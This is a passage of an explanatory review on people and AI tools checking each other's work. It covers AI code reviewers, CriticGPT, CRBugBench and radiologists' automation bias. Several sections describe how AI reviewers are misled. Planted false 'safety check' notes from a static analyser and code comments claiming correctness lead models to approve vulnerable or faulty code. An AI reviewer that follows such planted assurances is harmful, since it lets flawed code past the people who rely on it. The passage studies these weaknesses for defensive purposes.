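| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and the decisions behind it | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
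| Management rewards or encourages reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |

Asking authors to run an AI review before submitting also ranked first among the ways of using AI tools, and 69% had used it or seen it used. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring this step. It gives authors a chance to understand their changes and fix simple faults before a colleague spends time on them. It may not help much if the author just passes the AI's comments to another AI tool. One engineering manager asks his team to run a review agent first, then runs the same check himself to see whether they did.

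These rankings are opinions about what helps, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether the measures improved reviews. Judging by the totals, some people also seem to have voted for measures they had never tried.

Meta uses a system called RADAR to reduce the number of code changes that people review. RADAR estimates how likely each change is to cause problems. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify for automatic review, but the limit is 50% for some approved types of AI-generated change. An AI reviewer must then find every part of the change safe, and the change must pass automatic checks. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that these changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they would probably have caused fewer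 incidents than other changes even if people had reviewed them.

Reducing the queue doesn't ensure that authors understand what they submit. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it without help from AI. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work. If people could not explain a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.75^17). Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for companies developing the most advanced AI and have not yet tried them.

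Developers in the Newman survey reported no helpful strategy against over-reliance. Some interviewees avoided AI review agents because they feared losing their understanding of the code, but this also meant going without the agents' help in finding faults. Even the most popular remedy could make over-reliance worse, because reviewers may read a change less carefully if they know an AI tool has already checked it.

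## AI-written code reviews given to human reviewers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI-written review changes how closely people read code. In the experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed short programs containing deliberately inserted bugs, and for some programs they started from a review by GPT-4. They found no more of the inserted bugs with GPT-4's review than without it. Current models catch far more bugs than GPT-4 did, but the way people use AI-written reviews may have changed less.

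### Three versions of the same task

The developers had 11.4 years of programming experience on average. The researchers chose six programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, and prepared a Java and a Python version of each. They seeded 48 faults across the 12 versions. Some were logic errors, but most were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the code.

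Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition:

- **No AI review.** The developer started from nothing.
- **GPT-4 review.** The developer started from GPT-4's comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add others.
- **Complete review.** The developer started from comments that covered every seeded fault. The researchers wrote these themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told the developers that a tool had generated them.

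The results cover 72 reviews, 24 for each condition:

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the list supplied (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the finished review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded faults reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time in minutes (mean / median) | 42 / 37 | 56 / 42 | 57 / 50 |
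| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues say that developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 reported, although the mean counts (7.1 of 8.8) give 81%. Averaging each review's own percentage could give the higher figure if developers deleted a larger share of the issues from longer lists.

The extra issues in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the seeded faults, 1.8 for the other faults that unaided developers found, and 1.6 for the other issues in GPT-4's reviews. One GPT-4 comment was that a method's logic was sound but that an explanation could be added. But GPT-4 missed a serious bug in a program that used base 8 instead of base 16 to produce hexadecimal numbers.

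### How a partial list causes omission errors

A partial list can cause omission errors by drawing the reviewer's time and attention to the flagged places.

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the seeded faults on average. If developers had also found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when working alone, the finished reviews would have covered about 71%. The actual median was 50%, which suggests that developers found only about one in seven of the faults GPT-4 missed.

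This estimate is rough because it combines a mean with a median and assumes that the unlisted faults were no harder to find. If GPT-4 mostly listed faults that developers would have noticed anyway, the total could have stayed at 50% even if the developers had searched as thoroughly as before.

Other results suggest that developers did search less when they had GPT-4's list. By subtraction, they added 4.7 issues of their own to the list, compared with 7.7 when they started from nothing. Some of this difference arises because they had no reason to add issues already on the list. Across all reviews, developers commented on 484 different lines without AI and 371 with GPT-4's list, although the typical review covered a similar number of lines in both conditions.

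The narrower coverage matters most when several people review the same code, because a second reviewer adds less protection if both start from the same AI-written review. In one example, three unaided developers raised eight issues in places that neither of the others had mentioned. Three developers who started from GPT-4's review of the same program raised only three such issues.

With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit or harm. GPT-4's estimated effect on the odds of finding a given fault was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double.

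### Why a correct list still takes time

Even the complete review didn't save time. Developers who received it took longer on average than those who worked alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for developers who wrote their reviews from scratch.

A correct comment saves the developer from having to find the fault, but the developer still has to understand the code well enough to tell whether the comment is right. The developers also didn't know the list was complete, so they had good reason to read the rest of the program. Skipping that reading would have saved time, but developers with GPT-4's list would have missed more than half of the seeded faults.

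OpenAI applied similar reasoning when it built the AI reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of showing a flag as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Suppose that catching a fault now saves an hour later, a human reviewer takes 10 minutes to check a flag from an AI-written review, and a false alarm wastes another five. The flag is worth showing if it has at least about a 23% chance of being right. If catching the fault would save only 12 minutes, the chance has to be at least about 88%. A long list of minor issues can therefore take more time than it saves, even when most of the issues are real.

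### CriticGPT and invented bugs

AI reviewers can also report bugs that don't exist. OpenAI studied this problem with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The company uses human ratings to train its models, and a rater who overlooks a bug may reward the model for writing it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained the critic in three main steps:

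1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it during review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors compared and rated several critiques of the altered code.
3. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

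The inserted bugs gave the contractors a known fault to judge each critique against. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. On code with natural bugs, raters preferred the AI-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

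The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe, but they differed from the mistakes a model normally makes. The natural bugs were easier for people to spot, since someone had already found them. Neither set contained natural bugs that people had missed, which are the ones a co-audit tool most needs to catch.

In a separate trial, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating, so about three-quarters of the reported problems were minor, mistaken or unconvincing. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported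 a problem.

Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. To control this trade, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

Raising the length modifier favours longer critiques, which usually improves recall and lowers precision. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would help raters most.

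They also gave some contractors a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept or deleted these comments but less often added their own. The resulting critiques compared as follows:

| Who wrote the critique | Thoroughness | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Similar to CriticGPT alone | In between |

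The contractors therefore improved the critic's precision but added little to its recall. Tufano's developers were less selective about the comments they received, but they also found few faults that the comments had missed.

### What current AI reviewers catch

Results from GPT-4-era models badly understate how well current models review code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared comments by GPT-4 Turbo and by people on the same GitHub pull requests. GPT-4 Turbo raised only 10% of the issues that the human reviewers raised, but about 40% of its other comments pointed to something meaningful.

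*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) introduced CRBugBench, a test of AI reviewers on real bugs. Its public part contains 1,000 tasks, each based on a pull request with a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before merging, and the other half were found afterwards. The AI reviewer can explore the repository but isn't told that the pull request contains a bug.

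In its five highest-ranked comments, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review cost about $3 and took just under 10 minutes.

The benchmark also suggests that the strengths of AI reviewers have changed. GPT-4 mostly added minor issues in Tufano's experiment, whereas the newer AI reviewers did relatively better on severe bugs and reliability problems, and people on maintainability.

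Together, Opus 5 and the original human reviewers would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half, so it assumes that people would still have found all the same bugs if they had seen the AI comments first. Tufano's results cast doubt on this assumption. If people stopped looking beyond the AI's top five comments, the combined rate could fall to 71.9%.

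Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 tasks from two large private repositories. A smaller share of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the changed lines alone (22.8%, compared with 46.1% in the public tasks), but this explained only about a fifth of the drop. In the public tasks, AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%.

Asking for a more comprehensive review didn't help Opus 5 much either. The number of comments rose by about 60%, but the share of bugs in the top five barely changed. Someone who read the whole list would have had much more to check for little benefit.

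AI reviewers do worse when tests have already filtered out the obvious bugs. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes written by AI agents for Django, a web framework. All the changes had passed a standard set of tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. No model accepted less than 45% of them at any setting.

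In total, the AI reviewers accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315. Shen and colleagues found that about 17% of Django changes that pass the standard tests fail the stricter ones. Of 1,000 changes that pass the standard tests, 167 would be wrong. At their overall error rates, the AI reviewers would approve about 98 of these wrong changes along with 762 correct ones. About 11% of the approved changes would still be wrong, so approval would be only modest evidence that a change was sound.

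The real error rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may check something the original request didn't require. Two of the three researchers also work on Trust My Bot, a product that relies on AI review.

### False alarms in newer tools

CRBugBench measures recall but not false alarms. Other recent studies have measured how often AI reviewers reject correct code, and some of the high rates partly reflect faulty test data. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an experiment by Jin and Chen in which AI reviewers had to judge, explain and fix programs. Jin and Chen's AI reviewers rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct, while Farrag's rejected 20.3% under the same scoring.

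Farrag then found that the original verification code had never run one benchmark's checks, so some programs labelled correct had bugs. With corrected labels, false rejections fell to 5.9%, or 3.7% when the AI reviewers gave only a verdict. False alarms could still do damage, because some edits the reviewers proposed for programs that were already correct introduced new failures.

The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers found almost all the flaws planted in statistical scripts but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. Statistical scripts may leave more room for disagreement about the right method than short programming exercises do.

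OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its Codex reviewer to reduce false alarms, because it expected developers to bypass a noisy tool. Giving the reviewer access to the whole repository and letting it run code improved recall and reduced false alarms. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Earlier AI tools did much worse on GitHub. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 0.9% to 19.2% of their valid comments led to changes, compared with 60% of valid comments written by people.

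Like other acceptance rates, these shares don't measure precision. They are also hard to compare with the 89% in Tufano's experiment. Those developers only had to leave a comment in the review, while developers on a real project have to change the code.

Greater precision could also encourage over-reliance. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. Many developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues already worried that AI made them look less closely.

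### AI reviewers that accept another tool's assurance

Teams can add a second checker to catch what the first one misses. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) found that using more AI reviewers caught more important bugs but raised more false alarms. Filtering the comments with another AI step reduced the false alarms but could also remove comments about real bugs.

A second checker helps most if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. They may not be if it reads the first one's results. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with AI reviewers that looked for security vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions. The AI reviewers also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For some functions, the researchers replaced true notes with false ones of two kinds:

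- A false assurance described a missing safety check as present in a vulnerable function.
- A false alarm described an existing safety check as missing or ineffective in a repaired function.

A reviewer could disprove either kind by reading the function. One false assurance, for example, cited a line as a safety check when the line only returned an error code.

The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Two other models lost 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the "missing" check and found it.

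To compare models, Liu and Gao measured how far false notes moved the verdicts in the direction of their claim:

A = (increase in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

Both increases are relative to true notes about the same operations. A positive value means that false assurances were more persuasive than false alarms. This measure is more informative than accuracy alone, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable may look resistant to false alarms only because they can change few of its answers. The measure averaged +0.16 across seven models that the researchers hadn't used to develop it.

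The AI reviewers could often have recognised the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During ordinary reviews, it disputed only 28% of the false assurances but 80% of the false alarms. It seems to have missed the false assurances mainly because it didn't check them, much as a person may not examine code that a tool has cleared.

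A second checker can still help. Suppose a first tool wrongly clears 30 of every 100 vulnerable functions. If deepseek-chat missed 25% of these, as it did with true notes, seven or eight would get past both checks. If it missed 36%, as it did with false assurances, about 11 would.

Instructions to treat the notes as unverified didn't reliably help. One version raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain was only seven percentage points, which could have been chance. Checking the notes in a separate step, then telling the AI reviewer which ones the code contradicted, raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on another set. A second model improved by only six percentage points, which could also have been chance.

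The experiment used invented notes and isolated functions, and it didn't include models from Anthropic or OpenAI. But Yang and colleagues saw similar mistakes in a few CRBugBench tasks. In one, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description stated it worked as intended. In another, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code and looked for problems elsewhere in the file.

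### Whether people should review first

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has finished their own. Crupi and colleagues also suggest using AI as a further check after human review. This order should preserve the independent search on which the 82.1% estimate depends. But Tufano's experiment didn't test this order, and it wouldn't save reviewing time.

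*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred to receive an AI review at the start rather than ask the AI questions as they worked. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

Seeing comments first can also help reviewers. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A team with too much to review could therefore show AI comments first on routine changes, and ask people to review the code before seeing them where a missed fault would be serious.

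## Radiologists reading scans with AI suggestions

Radiologists worked with computer suggestions long before programmers had AI reviewers, and researchers have measured how right and wrong suggestions affect them. Researchers can often check the answers because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up shows whether a patient had cancer, whereas in code review people can disagree about whether a flagged line is a fault.

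Reading a scan with AI support isn't co-audit in the strict sense, because the scan isn't the output of an AI system. The advice is also short, usually a category, a score or a mark on the image. A programmer who doubts a co-audit tool's comment can run the code, but a radiologist often has to decide from the scan and the patient's history. Both have to decide when to trust a tool that is usually right, so the medical results are useful evidence about how professionals react to advice. They don't show how many faults professionals would find in AI-written code or text.

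### Twelve wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine whether a patient needs a follow-up scan or a biopsy. They also saw a suggested category, which the researchers said came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

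| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. Experience helped when a suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group then chose the wrong category more than half the time. The five radiologists in that group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

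The drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit of right advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have been correct 60% of the time on their own, right suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40. The real split is unknown because, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers didn't measure how the radiologists performed without suggestions.

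The AI's suggestions were correct in the first 10 cases, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before they saw a wrong one. A radiologist who saw a wrong suggestion on the first mammogram might have been more careful. People who use a good tool at work also see it succeed many times before it fails, so this order made the experiment more realistic in this respect. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* reported that Dratsch and colleagues worried that radiologists who had built up trust might "stop critically engaging with the AI results".

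The error rate was much less realistic. Thirty per cent of the suggestions after the opening were wrong, which gave the radiologists many chances to notice that the system was unreliable. A tool that is rarely wrong might mislead people more often when it is wrong, but it would cause fewer mistakes overall. At the accuracy rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would classify about 62% of mammograms correctly if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and about 77% if 5% were.

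### Experience and false flags

Experience made a clearer difference in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. The system placed at least one false flag on ten of the scans.

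Working alone, the three inexperienced radiologists confidently ruled out an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely flagged spots. When they saw the flags, they did so in only 7 of 30, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. The three moderately experienced radiologists confidently ruled out an aneurysm 18 times alone and 14 times with the flags, a difference that could have been chance. The three very experienced radiologists did so 19 times both with and without the flags.

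The inexperienced radiologists also benefited most from the AI. Their sensitivity, the medical term for recall, rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Across all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and readings took about a quarter less time.

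Two of the radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI flag even if they doubted it. When the flag is a false alarm, this fear can lead to an unnecessary scan, regardless of how jurors would judge a radiologist who ignored the flag.

Training also seemed to protect residents (doctors training as radiologists) from wrong AI estimates in a simulation. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents 15 invented breast cases, each with a right or wrong AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases with right estimates and 45.3% of cases with wrong ones. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 90.7% and 89.3%.

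These advanced residents are unlikely to be better at resisting bad advice than radiologists with 15 years of experience, so the task probably explains much of the difference in results. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, not images, and the wrong estimates typically differed from the right ones by about 41 percentage points. A trained person could see that the number didn't fit the description. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the image before they could notice a conflict.

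### Cancers the AI did not flag

A false flag draws the radiologist's attention to the AI's mistake. When the AI misses something, the radiologist has to find it without that help, and long experience may protect less against misses than against false flags.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

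With the AI, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it falsely flagged, compared with 21% when working alone. One possible reason is that the AI attached a score to each flag, and a low score reassured readers about something they already found suspicious.

Both results also mean that readers called fewer women back for further tests with the AI. The share called back fell by 32 percentage points for the missed cancers and by 18 points for the falsely flagged healthy cases. Some of the lost sensitivity may therefore reflect a general reluctance to call women back in the second round, rather than a reaction to the absence of an AI flag.

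*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift with AI from the same company. The study used 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had previously missed.

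When other radiologists first read these mammograms during ordinary screening, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study readers gradually realised that their list contained many cancers and became quicker to suspect one. The AI, which the researchers had set up for ordinary screening, then shifted them back towards its own balance of misses and false alarms. Experiments with many seeded errors in code could have the same problem, because reviewers who expect faults may search harder than they would at work.

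### Correct predictions that radiologists underweighted

Radiologists can also make too little use of good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimate of the probability that each condition was present. The AI agreed with a panel of five specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Yet seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average.

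Unlike doctors who dismiss drug alerts unread, these radiologists did respond to the advice. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. To find out whether they moved far enough, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of the form

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Here "own odds" are the radiologist's odds that the condition is present before seeing the prediction, and "AI evidence" is the factor by which the prediction should multiply them. A radiologist who combined the two correctly would have b = d = 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

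Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 16. The radiologist should then put the chance at 80% (odds of 4 to 1). With the estimated weights, the radiologist would reach only about 38%.

Radiologists who underweight the AI's predictions should still benefit from them, since even a small adjustment in the right direction should help. But the radiologists also seemed to treat the predictions as independent of their own assessments, although both were based on the same X-ray. They could count the same visual sign twice and adjust too far or even in the wrong direction. The predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when they were uncertain. On average, these effects cancelled out.

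Experience didn't reliably predict which radiologists benefited from the AI in this experiment. Experience may help people recognise bad advice without helping them judge how much weight to give good advice. The format of the advice could also matter, since Dratsch's radiologists saw a ready-made answer in the same format they had to use, while Agarwal's saw probabilities. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because radiologists can underweight advice on average and still rely on it too much in particular cases.

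Doctors have also gained little from a language model that outperformed them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This trial is closer to checking AI-written text than the X-ray experiment is, though the physicians were using the model to help solve cases, not reviewing its finished answers.

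### Results from real screening

The strongest evidence that AI support helps comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 participants. It randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted mammograms by risk, so that usually one radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the highest-risk ones, and it also marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports these results:

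| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group also needed 44% less reading work. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could have been due to chance, but the results showed that AI support was not worse by more than the trial's permitted margin. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, so it can't show how many of the extra detections helped the patient.

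Earlier screening software gives reason to doubt that every AI system will do as well. As the radiologist Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, clinics in the United States widely adopted computer-aided detection, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women didn't find the expected benefit. In November 2026, England launched a larger AI trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

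### How AI can help overall and still mislead

AI support can improve the total even if radiologists become much worse at finding the cancers it misses. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the AI flags 90 of the cancers and misses 10. Radiologists might then find the following numbers:

| | Of the 90 flagged cancers | Of the 10 missed by the AI | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 68 | 7 | 75 |
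| With AI | 78 | 4 | 82 |

These numbers are invented, but the fall from seven to four is similar to the one Taib and colleagues measured. The radiologists lose three cancers and gain 10. If the AI missed 35 of the 100 cancers and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would find about 70 with it and 74 without it. In Taib's test set, the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%). A test with so many misses is useful for measuring omission errors but can't show whether the tool would do more harm than good in ordinary screening.

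MASAI has the opposite limitation, because it measured the total effect without separating the cancers that radiologists found because of a flag from those they overlooked because there wasn't one. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. The size of that harm in everyday screening is therefore uncertain, although the overall benefit in Sweden is well established.

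The gains and losses from AI support may have the same cause. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately while spending more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but a cancer it hasn't marked is in the part of the image that now gets less attention. Similarly, the developers in Tufano's study added few faults to GPT-4's list.

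Taib and colleagues suggest that companies should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss many false flags. But a more sensitive AI would usually produce more flags, and median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no flags to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Less experienced readers may also be worse at dismissing the extra false flags.

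Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own view before opening the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) followed this order with 10 residents, who rated images without AI and later saw its output alongside their original ratings. The residents changed only 9.7% of their ratings, but among breasts that experts rated suspicious, the share the residents also rated suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group reread the images without AI, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from a second look.

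Agarwal and colleagues instead favour having either the AI or an unaided radiologist decide most cases. This would avoid the errors people make when they combine the AI's opinion with their own, and it would preserve independent human judgement on the cases radiologists still read. But nobody would catch the AI's mistakes on the cases it decided alone. Dividing code or text review this way makes sense only where someone has measured how much the AI reviewer misses on that kind of work.

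## Sound warnings and fixes that reviewers reject

People who see many false alarms can get used to dismissing a tool's flags, including the correct ones. Some people may also reject sound work because they believe an AI wrote it. Both can lead to under-reliance. Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from hospitals, where doctors have worked with automatic drug warnings for decades. The evidence on how people treat work they believe an AI wrote comes mainly from code review.

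### Drug alerts and justified overrides

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against a set of rules and may display an alert, for example because the drug interacts with another one the patient takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

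Many of these overrides are good decisions. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists legitimate reasons to override an alert, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical choice. An alert can also be true and still be bad advice. Two drugs may interact, but a doctor who has already arranged blood tests to monitor the effect may be right to prescribe them together. Overriding that alert isn't under-reliance, because the advice was wrong for the patient.

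To separate good overrides from bad ones, researchers ask experts to go through them and judge each one. The results vary enormously. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five studies assessed what happened to patients. An earlier review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, gives ranges for different kinds of alert:

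| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides that experts considered appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |
| Older patients | 2.1%–87.1% | 14.3%–57% |

Experts within a study usually agreed closely, so the wide ranges probably reflect differences between hospitals, alerts and criteria. The table also shows why the override rate is a poor measure of how well clinicians override alerts. Clinicians dismissed at least 82% of dose alerts, often correctly. In some studies they dismissed far fewer alerts about older patients, yet experts never approved of more than 57% of those overrides.

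The override rate can be much higher than the rate of under-reliance, as older data from primary care show. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011, of which clinicians accepted 40% and overrode about 14,900. Experts examined 496 of the overrides and considered 68.2% appropriate. If that share held for all of them, clinicians wrongly overrode about 4,750 alerts. If every accepted alert was correct, clinicians rejected 4,750 of about 14,690 correct alerts. Under-reliance was then 32%, roughly half the 60% override rate. If some accepted alerts were wrong, under-reliance was higher. The estimate is rough because the examined overrides came only from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

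Few researchers collect the information needed for this calculation. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that 10 reported override rates but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. It proposes measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline.

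Ray and colleagues also argue that the remedy depends on the cause. If clinicians override every kind of alert at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a likely explanation and fewer alerts may help. If they wrongly dismiss one kind in particular, they may be underestimating its seriousness. In that case, removing alerts could do harm, and stating the danger more clearly might work better.

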